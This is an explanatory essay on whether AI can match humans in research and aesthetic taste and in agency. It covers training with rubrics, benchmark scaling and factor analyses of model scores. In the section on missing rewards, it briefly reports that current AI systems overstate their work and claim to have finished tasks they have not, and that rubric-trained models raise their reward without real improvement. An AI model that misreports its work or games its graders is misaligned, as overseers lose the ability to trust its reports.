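# Will AI match or surpass humans at taste and agency? The evidence on how capability scales

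## What taste and agency mean, and why humans are said to lead in them

People often name taste and agency as abilities in which humans will stay ahead of AI. Taste, roughly, is judging what is good or worth doing. Agency is starting and steering work without waiting for instructions. Both words are used loosely, and people who disagree about whether AI will catch up do not always mean the same things by them.

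Suppose a researcher has time to run only one of ten experiments, any of which a competent laboratory could carry out. She can't calculate which to pick. She may think that three would only confirm what everybody already believes, a fourth would give a result nobody could interpret, and another, which looks dull, would settle a question that several other projects depend on. If she is right about such things more often than her colleagues, she has better taste.

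Taste is the ability to judge which of several works, ideas or projects is better when no mechanical check decides the matter. The essay *Can Machines Learn Taste?* quotes a shorter definition from Thais Castello Branco, whose company Taste Labs turns expert judgments into data for AI developers: "the bar of quality in the absence of correctness". Having a preference, such as liking tea better than coffee, does not make someone a good judge.

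Research taste is the same ability applied to research. *rTaste* (2026), a test of AI research agents, follows the mathematician Richard Hamming in defining it as the ability to judge, before the outcomes are known, which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. The judgment must come first because anyone can say afterwards which experiment was good. *IdeaTaste* (2026), another test, uses a wider definition that includes choosing what to read and which methods to try. It makes sense to also include judgments made during the work, such as which results to trust and when to stop.

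### The parts of agency

Someone can know which experiment is best and still not run it. Taste guides what we want to do, and agency determines what we will do, according to Julie Zhuo's essay *When AI Has Better Taste Than You*, which grew out of a conversation with Ivan Zhao, chief executive of the software company Notion. More exactly, agency is the capacity to start, choose and steer one's own course of action. It has at least four parts, which people tend to treat as one.

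One year, the researcher spends six weeks on the seventh experiment and finishes it despite a broken sensor and two failed calibrations. This is persistence on a set task, and it would be the same if her supervisor had picked the experiment. Halfway through, the readings don't fit any hypothesis she had in mind, so she runs some small side tests to work out what she should be measuring. Here she is exploring to find out what the goal is. One evening she notices an error in a dataset that the whole department uses. She shows initiative by correcting it and warning the others, though nobody asked her to check it. At the end of the year she drops the subject because she has come to think that a different problem matters more.

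When she chooses which problems matter, she exercises the part of agency closest to taste, because the choice can only be as good as her judgment. Agency also involves acting on that judgment, at some personal sacrifice, when nobody has given her the options.

People can have any of these without the others. A contractor may work tirelessly on a brief but never do anything outside it, and a bright student may start twenty projects unasked and finish none. Agency therefore can't be measured as a single quantity. Chai and Railton (2025) make this point in *Agency in Humans and AI* with a more detailed list of seven capacities: representing the surroundings, having goals, forming expectations about the value of actions, deciding, planning, learning from surprises, and doing all this without outside control. Each comes in degrees, and every agent has a profile across them. For example, a robot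 vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts itself when the floor is dusty has some of these capacities to a low degree.

Chai and Railton observe that in most current AI systems, humans still specify the goals and the system chooses only sub-goals and plans. For example, a passenger names the destination and the driverless car works out the route. They don't think this limit is inherent to agency, because animals and people revise their final goals as well as their plans. But it does affect how to interpret an impressive performance. AlphaZero, the game-playing program, learned chess by playing against itself and found entirely novel moves, but people had decided that it should play chess. Similarly, a system that works alone for a day on a task from its user has shown persistence, but not yet whether it can judge which tasks are worth a day's work.

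### Why taste is hard to score

To compare the researcher's taste with a machine's, we need to know which judgments are right, and by definition no mechanical check can determine that. David Hume faced the same difficulty in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). He held that beauty exists only in the mind of the beholder, yet he thought it absurd to rate all writers alike. His solution was to rely on the "joint verdict" of qualified critics, people who had long practice, had compared many works and were free of prejudice.

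An expert-agreement measure turns Hume's solution into a test. The tester shows a panel of experts pairs of ideas, records which one they prefer in each pair, and scores a model by how often it makes the same choice. The test is quick and fairly cheap, but it cannot show that a model judges better than the panel. Suppose the experts pick the better idea in 80 pairs out of 100. A model that copies their choices scores 100 percent, while a model that always picks the better idea scores 80 percent, because the test counts its 20 disagreements as mistakes. A model can still do better than a single expert at predicting what the whole panel will prefer.

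*Can Machines Learn Taste?* points out that the Paris Salon jury that rejected the Impressionists was just the kind of body Hume described. A critic who preferred the rejected paintings would have scored badly when measured against its judgments.

Panels also disagree among themselves, so the answer key they provide is imprecise as well as fallible. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts scored the same 50 machine-written research proposals, and their scores correlated at 0.56, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), people chose the better of competing proposals, and their agreement was 0.238 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance level and 1 is complete agreement. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), three graduate students with reviewing experience compared a model's proposals with others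 derived from published papers, and they were unanimous only 5 to 12 percent of the time. These groups are small, and in the last case the proposals may have been close in quality. Still, nobody can agree perfectly with judges who disagree with each other, and taking a majority vote or an average only partly solves this problem.

The alternative is an outcome measure, which scores a choice by what happened afterwards, such as whether the experiment worked or how often other researchers cited the paper. Neither the experts nor the model decides the right answer, so the model can score above or below the experts. But outcomes are slow and noisy. A well-chosen experiment often fails and a poor one sometimes gets lucky, so skill only shows over many choices. A good idea can also fail because someone carried it out badly. And when a researcher has the time and money to run only one of ten experiments,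 the other nine have no outcomes unless someone finds the resources to run them too.

Some recent tests try to avoid the wait by using published literature. *IdeaTaste* gives language models a field's papers up to 2025, has them write research proposals, and scores the proposals by how closely they match what the same research community published in 2026. The scores therefore depend on what happened later, but what a community publishes largely reflects what its members thought worth doing. A brilliant proposal that nobody pursued counts as a miss, just as it would with a panel. In a blinded review, experts gave the lowest marks to proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper, which suggests that those ideas were weak rather than overlooked. This evidence is useful, but it also relies on expert opinion.

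### The public dispute

The claim that taste will remain a human strength became common in the technology industry in February 2026. *Is taste a 'new core skill'?* (2026), a Business Insider report, traces that month's debate to a post by Paul Graham, a co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, who wrote that once everybody can make anything, "the big differentiator is what you choose to make". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, followed with "Taste is a new core skill", and Dane Knecht, the chief technology officer of Cloudflare, agreed with Graham. Fortune (2026) reported Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that context, taste and a feel for where the field is going make the best research teams. The developer Shawn Wang gave a practical reason in a New York Times article, reprinted in The Star as *Is taste the one thing AI can’t replace?*, saying that when any idea is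 easy to turn into a product, people will be tempted to make all of them, and most should not exist.

Graham's prediction is about scarcity. If machines make execution plentiful, more of the value lies in choosing what to execute. That could be true even if machines chose better than people do, so the prediction does not by itself show that humans lead. Graham's older essays arguably weaken the case for a human lead. In 2002 he argued that if taste were only personal preference, nobody could get better at design, and in *Is There Such a Thing as Good Taste?* (Graham, 2021) he argued by reductio that good taste exists. If taste is a skill that people acquire with practice, machines might be able to acquire it too.

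Others do claim that humans will keep their lead. Osmani, in *Earning taste and judgment*, reports the programmer Kent Beck's view that AI agents are unlikely ever to have taste. *Can Machines Learn Taste?* argues for a similar conclusion. In its account, a machine can learn only the taste of one person or panel at one time, and only so far as someone can write it down as rules. It cannot notice when circumstances change and the rules no longer fit, and it cannot move taste forward as the Impressionists did, because it has no point of view of its own. The argument depends mostly on this last claim, that a machine has no point of view, which the essay asserts without much support.

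Nguyen, in *Why We Like Things*, is more tentative. She grants that her own training as a designer, years of looking at images followed by years of feedback, sounds much like the training of a model. But she doubts that scale is what counts, because the short-story writers she most admires have read far fewer books than any large model, and she still prefers their stories. Following Kant and Hannah Arendt, she also treats a judgment of taste as an attempt to win other people's agreement. In her view, people therefore refine taste by explaining themselves to each other.

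Zhuo sees the human advantage in agency rather than taste. She calls taste a "fragile fortress" because much of it amounts to predicting what a discerning audience will value, and AI systems are good at prediction. Her case for agency is that people still decide what these systems should optimize, though she adds "for now, at least".

The investor and writer Will Manidis argues in "Against Taste" that choosing is a poor role to be left with, even if people may do it better than machines. The Star quotes him calling the talk of taste a "fundamental demotion" of human agency. In *Taste is a new core skill*, didoriot explains that this moves people from the beginning of creation, where they take part in making things, to the end, where they evaluate what something else has made. New Models' *NM Content Today* (2026) credits Manidis with a good observation, that patrons once paid for art meant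 for God or the public while collectors now buy mostly for themselves, but finds the essay as a whole ahistorical. The critic Kyle Chayka suspects the industry's motives. In *Why tech bros are obsessed with "taste"*, he calls what he sees as an attempt to give unpopular products a humane look "taste-washing".

Another group accepts that people with good taste are ahead today but expects the lead to shrink. *Taste Is Not a Moat* compares taste to "alpha", the return investors earn above the market, which decays as others copy their strategy. It argues that a person's judgment is valuable only relative to what AI does by default, and that the default keeps improving, partly because people's choices and clicks end up in the data for later models. The evidence is largely the author's own work, where he used to write the designs while AI wrote the code, and the model now increasingly does both.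 In *AI has taste now, too*, henryaj distinguishes craft taste, which concerns form once the aim is fixed, from editorial taste, which concerns what to include and whom to please. He thinks machines have largely caught up in craft taste. He believes top fashion designers and creative directors are still ahead in editorial taste, but that there are far fewer such jobs than people suppose.

Some people deny that humans have much of a lead. Nan Yu, head of product at the software company Linear, told his readers that "you probably don't have better taste than AI". The literary scholar Leif Weatherby, whom Nguyen interviewed, says that language models already have judgments of taste built into them, from sources such as the literary criticism they train on and people's ratings of their answers. He attributes the talk of taste as the last human preserve to anxiety among industry leaders. The entrepreneur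 Matt Shumer made the more general claim that an AI can learn anything it can train on.

### How developers train and test a language model

Whether Shumer is right depends on what models can learn from during training. A language model is a program with very many adjustable numerical settings. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer runs trillions of words of text through it. The model predicts each next word or fragment of a word, and the training procedure adjusts the settings slightly to make the actual continuation more likely. The finished model can continue almost any kind of text in a fitting way, including criticism and research papers. But it learned mostly from ordinary web text, and the best writing is a tiny fraction of the total.

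In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, something scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Sometimes the scores come from people who compare answers and say which they prefer. *Can Machines Learn Taste?* and henryaj blame this stage for the blandness of machine prose, because raters tend to reward what is agreeable and safe. If they are right, the blandness reflects the raters developers have used so far, and other raters might produce something else. In other cases a program does the scoring, for example by running code to see whether it passes its tests. Researchers call this a verifiable reward, and there isn't one for the choice among ten experiments.

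Developers compare the resulting models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A model's score depends on its training and also on test-time compute, the computation it uses while answering. A tester can increase test-time compute by letting the model reason for longer, or by having it write many answers and then selecting one, so the same model can get quite different scores on the same benchmark.

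## Arguments that taste and agency will follow general capability, and arguments against

People who expect AI to catch up in taste usually argue from precedent. In its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, grants that people are still ahead in research taste. But it suggests that research taste may be "just another AI capability" that systems fail at for a while and then master, and gives as examples explaining why a joke is funny, theory of mind (working out what somebody else knows or believes) and linguistic riddles.

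Written out, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems used to fail at several skills that seemed to need human insight.
2. Later systems became good at those skills.
3. Research taste resembles them in whatever respect made the improvement possible.
4. The progress in models that brought the improvement will continue.
5. So AI systems will probably become good at research taste too.

Anthropic is more cautious, saying only that taste "might" follow the pattern and that it is unclear whether today's training methods and architectures could produce good judgment about which problems to work on. It separately argues that AI progress would speed up even if models never acquired taste.

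### How good the precedents are

The essay names the three skills in one sentence and cites no test results for them. Models plausibly improved at all three, but Anthropic picked the examples after the models had succeeded, so they don't show how often machines learn skills that critics said they never would. To measure that, we would need to take a list critics made years ago of things machines would never do well, and count the items that machines now do well.

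Creative writing might not always improve along with reasoning. In *The Future of Taste*, an essay about the models of early 2025, Drago judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a better writer than o1 pro, although o1 pro belonged to a line of models that did very well on problems with definite answers. This is one person's impression of models that OpenAI has since replaced.

Anthropic also makes the broader claim that every capability it can measure has so far followed the same curve, including "squishier" ones such as code quality. But this claim covers only capabilities that can be measured, and *Benchmarking Real Work* argues that existing evaluations contain too few fuzzy tasks, where the goal is unclear or it is hard to check whether anyone has reached it. If taste were the exception to the curve, it would also be one of the capabilities that evaluations are least likely to capture.

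The third premise is the weakest. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train AI to do. Riddles and jokes have more of these properties than choosing among ten experiments does.

| Property | Solving a riddle | Explaining a joke | Choosing one experiment out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| People agree on what a good answer is | Yes | Mostly | Often not |
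| Checking an answer takes seconds | Yes | Yes, for a reader | No, it takes weeks or years |
| One can check many answers at once | Yes | Yes | Only with the money to run them all |
| The check tracks quality closely | Yes | Fairly closely | No, good choices often fail |
| One can rank answers by degree | Partly | Yes | Roughly, and late |

Another difference is that the joke is already complete when the model explains it, while the experiment hasn't happened yet. Still, no simple program can tell a good explanation of a joke from a bad one, so if models did learn to explain jokes, the lack of a mechanical check didn't prevent it.

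The fourth premise assumes that general progress also improves particular skills. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* doubts this because developers train models on specific jobs, such as making a consultant's PowerPoint slides, which would be odd if they expected to have models soon that could learn such things on the job. The essay also considers that developers may do this simply because it is more efficient to teach a common skill once during training than to have every user's copy learn it again.

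Anthropic has some direct evidence that Claude's research judgment is improving. It examined sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, and picked out 129 moments when the researcher took a detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026.

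The researchers had chosen badly at all of those moments, so these percentages don't show that the models match them. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is more informative because both models faced the same situations, though a Claude judge may favor newer Claude models' suggestions for reasons other than merit.

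The precedents for agency are better, but they don't extend to choosing goals, which is the part in dispute. Anthropic describes how its employees advance from carrying out a specified task, to designing their own approach to a goal, to deciding which problems deserve work. Claude can now do much of what the first two stages require, but Anthropic reports large gaps in the third. Success at goals that people supply, such as AlphaZero's success at chess, is little evidence of an ability to choose goals.

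The argument that taste and agency will follow general capability would look much weaker if models kept improving on general benchmarks for several generations but got no better at choosing experiments, as judged by the outcomes. Anthropic acknowledges that more data and computing power may not produce the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one, although it thinks a stall is unlikely.

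### Missing rewards and late feedback

A common reason for expecting taste to lag is that developers have no automatic way to reward it. Wei proposes as a law that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), says that a model needs to practice, which means starting over, making many attempts and getting an automatic reward for each. A researcher choosing among ten possible experiments gets no such reward, and she can't go back and choose differently or try hundreds of times when each attempt takes weeks. Drago gives the example of founding companies. To train a model on that, someone would have to let it pitch an idea, start the firm and run it for years, many times over.

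Current models behave in ways that fit the objection. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes systems that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't. These faults appear mostly on larger tasks and tasks that a program can't easily check.

The usual reply is that people acquire taste without clean rewards. Young mathematicians and novelists get noisy, partial feedback rather than a verdict on each decision, and they use it to correct their own sense of how their work is going.

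This can't be the whole explanation. Suppose a researcher's picks succeed 55 percent of the time, where chance would give 50. She would need about 400 picks before that difference was twice the standard error, which would take 46 years at six weeks each. People must therefore learn from much more than success and failure. They see why an experiment failed, hear a supervisor's reasons and read about other people's mistakes. A model can read such things too, so the reply still holds if models can learn from reasons as efficiently as people do.

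Developers have begun to build substitutes for the missing reward. One is a rubric, a list of criteria that a second model uses to grade answers. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes how rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks without a checkable answer. The risk is that the model learns to get higher grades without writing better answers. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) found this in *Rubric Curriculum RL* when they trained a small model on short fiction with a fixed rubric. Its reward rose almost to the maximum, but its stories showed no consistent improvement over those of the original model.

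They solved this by adding new criteria during training. The model writes several stories for the same prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model compares them in pairs on one criterion at a time. A story's reward on that criterion is the share of the other stories that it beats. After every 100 training steps, a new criterion is added and gets half the total weight, while the older ones split the other half equally. With this method, the stories kept improving past 1,000 steps, and human readers preferred the trained model's stories to the original's 70.5 percent of the time.

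The method relies on what Motwani and colleagues call the generation-verification gap, which means that a model can often recognize the better of two stories even though it can't reliably write one as good. Their result shows that a model can improve at writing without human ratings or a stronger model to teach it. It does not show how the stories compare with those of human writers, and the method still needs a source for its criteria. The gap may also not exist in research. *rTaste* had agents propose five experiments each and pick one, and found no evidence that the pick was better than the agent's first proposal.

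Another substitute is to train on citations and other signals from the research community, an approach that *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) summarizes.

A different reply is that a task may look impossible to check only because models are still bad at it. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tests this idea with one task and 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6. Each model had three attempts at reproducing a published experiment in which two programs take turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The author listed 14 requirements for a correct version. Judged only as right or wrong, almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. GPT-4.1 and o3 were nearly right, with errors as small as a missing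 minus sign that made the two programs work together instead of against each other.

A checklist would have been useless for training the earliest models because they would have met almost none of its items. The author suspects that research ideas may be at that stage now, which is a fair reason not to read too much into years of unusable output. But a reproduction has a correct version, which the author could describe in 14 points, and we don't know whether a similar list exists for a good research direction.

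A commenter on *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* expects AI to automate tasks with slow or expensive feedback much sooner than tasks where feedback never settles whether the work was good. A strategy memo is hard to grade today but easier to grade in six months, once it is clear whether some of its predictions came true. For other judgments, there may never be an outcome that settles the question, so Anthropic used agreement among people as the ground truth when it tested how models judge research proposals.

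AI research may be a relatively easy case. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that it is "pretty verifiable", since a system can repeatedly try to improve various metrics. That is true once someone has chosen the metric. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, had Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 design benchmarks for AI research agents. Without human input, it produced one on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100, too easy to be of much use. Opus 5 scored 83.1 on the benchmark produced when a person gave the model one sentence saying what to test, and 65.9 on the one produced when a person gave it a detailed plan and selected the source material. The result without human input comes from a single run, and the source material may explain part of the difference. Li and colleagues expect the pattern to change as models improve.

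It would be hard to argue that taste needs its own rewards if a model whose reinforcement learning covered only mathematics and code began to choose better experiments, as measured by outcomes. The replies would fail if developers spent heavily on rubrics and delayed outcomes and the models improved only in the graders' opinion.

### What a model can't choose during pretraining

Some people accept that noisy rewards can be enough, but think the problem starts in pretraining, before reinforcement learning. They think a learner acquires taste by directing its own work and seeing the results, and a model can't do that during pretraining.

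Their account has three factors. The learner needs an internal evaluator, its own trained sense of whether an attempt is going well. It needs exploration, meaning what it tries and the concepts it thinks with as it does so. It also needs plasticity, so that later training can still change it.

AlphaZero is superb at evaluating positions but can't change how it searches. Its neural network estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win, and a search procedure uses those estimates to examine possible continuations. Training improves the network but doesn't change the search procedure, which programmers wrote. A human player can learn a new way to search. Once she starts thinking in terms of king safety, for instance, she can dismiss whole families of moves without looking at each one. But a new concept may be misleading, and she may not find out for a long time.

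A language model explores by writing out its reasoning before it answers. The same network produces the reasoning and the answer, so rewarding a good answer also strengthens the reasoning habits that led to it. In this respect the model is closer to the human player than to AlphaZero. In mathematics, it can test a conjecture on a simple example while it is still reasoning, but it may not be able to test a research direction until the project is over.

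Defenders of this account argue more generally that training shapes only what the learner is responsible for. They cite an experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, in which one kitten walked around a chamber while another rode in a gondola and saw the same things. Only the kitten that walked learned to coordinate movement with sight normally. They compare a model in pretraining to the kitten in the gondola, because the next word of the text is the same whatever the model predicts. They argue that by the time the model can act, its network has settled into predicting, so later training can sharpen what is there but can't add a new point of view.

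AlphaZero's search procedure is fixed, and a model does not choose its pretraining text. There is good evidence, though, that reinforcement learning can change how a model explores. While the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero with a simple rule-based reward, the model's answers grew from a few hundred tokens (words or fragments of words) to about ten thousand, and it got better at mathematics as they lengthened.

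The kitten experiment is evidence about sight and movement, so it applies to scientific or literary judgment only by analogy. Hume's qualified critics, after all, developed their taste largely by comparing other people's works.

The claim about plasticity is mostly conjecture. It draws on the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a network's random starting state already contains a small subnetwork that can do the job, and that training picks it out. Training may work this way, but later training might still be able to build something new. The defenders' own experiments, which they had not yet published when they made the argument, suggest that it can. They report that models can recognize text they have written themselves after later training, but not after pretraining alone.

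A direct test would be to train two models with the same amount of computation and let only one choose, from an early stage, what it reads and which experiments it runs. If the other model judged new research directions just as well, the account would be wrong. It would also count against the account if a model with ordinary pretraining consistently chose better experiments than leading researchers.

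### Taste as a stock that loses value

Having a say in one's training is of little use without something to learn from. On another view, research taste is a feel for which experiments will be informative, and people build it up by seeing many experiments, their own or other people's. It also goes out of date, because people forget and because the field moves on to questions where the old intuitions no longer apply. In this respect it behaves like a stock of capital. A simple version is:

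taste next year = (1 − d) × taste this year + s × E

Here E is the number of experiments the researcher sees in a year, s is how much she learns from each, and d is the share of her taste that goes stale each year. If these stay constant, her taste settles at s × E / d. If d is a quarter and she stops following experiments, she has about a third of her taste left after four years.

On this view, training a model on every textbook and paper gives it a large stock once, and that stock then starts to lose value. Greater intelligence helps by raising s but can't replace the experiments.

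Thinking for longer helps less and less. If a model generates ideas of normally distributed quality and always recognizes the best one, the best of 10 will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. A model that builds on its earlier ideas may do better, but at some point it needs results from testing them.

Many copies of a model could pool their experience, which may be the best reason to expect machines to overtake people even if the stock view is right. Researchers share what they know through papers and conversation, but much of it never gets into words. Copies of a model can exchange complete records, and a developer can train the next version on all of them. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a small example in which a group of Claude agents shared findings while studying whether a weaker model can reliably supervise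 a stronger one. In 800 combined hours, the agents recovered 97 percent of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had recovered about 23 percent in a week. However, people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

Pooling has its own limits. Running a thousand experiments at once yields less knowledge than running them in sequence, because none can build on the others' results. Copies with the same taste will tend to choose similar experiments and have the same blind spots. Copying a model also doesn't add laboratory capacity, so somebody still has to pay for the experiments.

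Models may also learn less from each case. In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2024) points out that AlphaZero played 44 million games in training, while rats in one experiment learned to drive a small vehicle in 24 short sessions. If a model learns a thousandth as much from each experiment as a human does, it needs a thousand times as many experiments to develop the same taste.

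The stock view can be tested by comparing two equally capable models, one whose knowledge of a field ends in 2024 and one whose knowledge is current. If the view is right, the first should choose experiments worse, especially where the field has moved quickly. If a more capable model chose well despite outdated knowledge, that would be evidence that taste follows general capability.

### Whether a machine can be an author

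Chiang's main argument is about art and does not depend on how efficiently machines learn. He describes art as the result of making a great many choices. A writer makes roughly ten thousand choices in a ten-thousand-word story, while someone who types a hundred-word prompt makes about a hundred. The program has to fill in the rest, either by roughly averaging other writers' choices, which is bland, or by imitating one writer, which is derivative.

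He adds that the small choices made during writing matter as much as the large ones, so a person can't supply the idea and leave the sentences to a machine. *IdeaTaste* found something similar in research, where models took up a community's tasks and methods but rarely arrived at the specific approaches that community later pursued.

Chiang makes an exception for people who control the tool closely. The film director Bennett Miller generated more than 100,000 images with DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, to get the 20 he exhibited, and Chiang thinks a person who works with such fine control can deserve to be called an artist. In *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), an interview published by Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, he still found it hard to imagine AI helping writers do good work, apart from a possible niche for using language models to write about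 language models.

*Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art* (2024), a reply in The Atlantic, objects that Chiang leaves no room for the many ways people might use these programs, though it agrees that the programs themselves lack thought and intention. Oliver (2024), in *Why Ted Chiang was wrong*, denies that the technology itself rules out good art, but admits he can't explain why AI wrote such poor poetry when it was so capable at other tasks.

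Chiang also counts only the choices of the person at the keyboard. The model selects every word of the story, but he doesn't count those selections as choices because he thinks a model intends nothing. ChatGPT can produce the words "I'm happy to see you", but it isn't happy to see anyone. An apology can be valuable even if its words are common, because somebody means it. A child's fan letter matters because it is heartfelt, and a more eloquent one from a machine would not be better. The blog post *AI can't make art, only you can* doesn't count choices and relies entirely on the claim that only humans can give a work its meaning.

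The claim that machine stories will be bland can be tested. It would be false if readers regularly preferred a model's stories to those of accomplished writers without knowing who wrote them. Such a result could not refute the claim that a work counts as art only when a person means something by it. If that claim is right, "surpassing humans" at art has no clear sense, however good the sentences become. Researchers could still find out how much audiences care whether a person made a work by telling them which works came from a machine and seeing whether they value those works less.

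Even if Chiang is right about authorship, a system that can't be an author might still be good at telling which of two novels is better, unless judging also requires having something at stake. Nguyen's view of taste as an attempt to win other people's agreement may imply that it does. Chiang's objection has little force in research, because a well-chosen experiment can settle a question even if whoever chose it meant nothing by it.

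## How scores rise together, and what would count as a step change

The claim that taste and agency will rise with general capability assumes that general capability exists. The evidence for it is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most others, even when the subjects have little to do with each other. General capability is the name for whatever common factor lies behind this pattern.

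Human test scores show the same pattern. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a single factor, called g, to explain it. The first factor usually accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in human test scores. Researchers now apply much the same statistical methods to AI models.

### One number per model

Comparing models over several years is awkward because each benchmark can only distinguish between models within a certain range of ability. The earliest GPT models would all score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while any recent model would get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense.

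Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by putting models and benchmarks on one scale. The team came from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, and Epoch publishes a regularly updated version of the scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. It rests on one equation:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The logistic function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. If a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50 percent. The slope determines how quickly the score climbs as capability increases. It is shallow when a benchmark mixes easy questions with hard ones, and steep when the questions are about equally hard, so that models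 go from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them within a narrow range of capability.

Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. A program then searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together came closest to reproducing all the scores. This works because the benchmarks have models in common. The program can compare an old model with a new one that was tested on none of the same benchmarks, if a model released between them shares a benchmark with each.

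Adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, so Epoch AI has to choose where the scale starts and how large a unit is. It does this by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An ECI of 142 is therefore meaningful only in terms of its distance from other models' scores.

A single score can make a model look good or bad at mathematics, depending on how difficult the benchmark is. GPT-5 mini, at a medium reasoning setting, had an ECI of about 142 in data from Epoch AI. It scored 78 percent on one set of competition mathematics problems and 19 percent on FrontierMath. The equation accounts for both scores by using the same capability for the model and a different difficulty for each benchmark.

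Ho and colleagues found that a single number for each model explained, on average, 81 percent of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71 percent on benchmarks with more than 25. They also compared this number with time horizons measured by the evaluation organization METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. The single number explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62 percent for individual benchmarks.

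In three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, capability on this scale rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. On average across the three families, ten times the compute raised capability by a bit more than a third of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. This figure is rough because the slopes differed a lot between families. It also leaves out improvements in training methods, which is why many forecasters prefer effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods.

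### One factor or several

The ECI equation represents capability as a single number. Researchers can check how far that assumption holds with principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation among models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what remains.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied it to about a hundred publicly available models. One component explained around 80 percent of the variation in scores, and three explained nearly all of it. The paper could also predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools, from its results on simpler tests that involved no such tasks. Those models and benchmarks are old now, but the result is relevant to agency because it suggests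 that the ability to do long tasks is not wholly separate from other abilities.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* repeated the exercise with newer benchmarks and found a weaker common factor. The main component accounted for about half of the variation. Twelve benchmarks made up 80 percent of its total weight, and their individual weights were all positive and fairly even, from 0.19 for the hardest part of FrontierMath to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

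The next component was only borderline significant by comparison with random data, but it had a recognizable meaning. These are its largest weights:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Carry out simulated office work | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operate a computer through its screen | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operate a computer through its screen | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Build factories in a video game | 0.33 |
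| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predict simple physics from a picture | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answer questions about videos | −0.35 |

A model with a high value on this component is better at long tasks with tools, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than its general capability would suggest. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, which is why the title includes the word "Claudiness". Ho and colleagues found the same pattern in the errors of their equation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted at fixing software, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark that uses images.

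So the clearest departure from a single general factor is in the abilities closest to agency, but these involve only one part of agency, which is persistence. In all four benchmarks with positive weights, people supply the goal and the model has to keep working until it reaches it.

The exact number of factors doesn't mean much. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that one factor analysis from 2023 found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modeling) while another from the same year found only one. It attributes such conflicts partly to collections of tests that aren't varied enough. The range of models also affects the result. If a dataset includes both very weak and very strong models, the gap between them will dominate, and a single factor will look more important than it would among the ten best models in a given month.

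### What the correlations leave out

Epoch AI compared benchmarks two at a time and found a median correlation of 0.68 for pairs in the same category and 0.79 for pairs in different categories. Both figures are high, though one would expect pairs in the same category to correlate more strongly. Epoch warns that the figures rest on few observations and a biased selection of models.

But much of the correlation could come from differences in release date. As Epoch AI notes, models released years apart differ on almost any task. Suppose two abilities have nothing in common except that developers improve both every year. If release date accounts for 80 percent of the variation in each, and the rest is unrelated, their scores will correlate at 0.8. Comparing models released within the same few months could give a fairer estimate.

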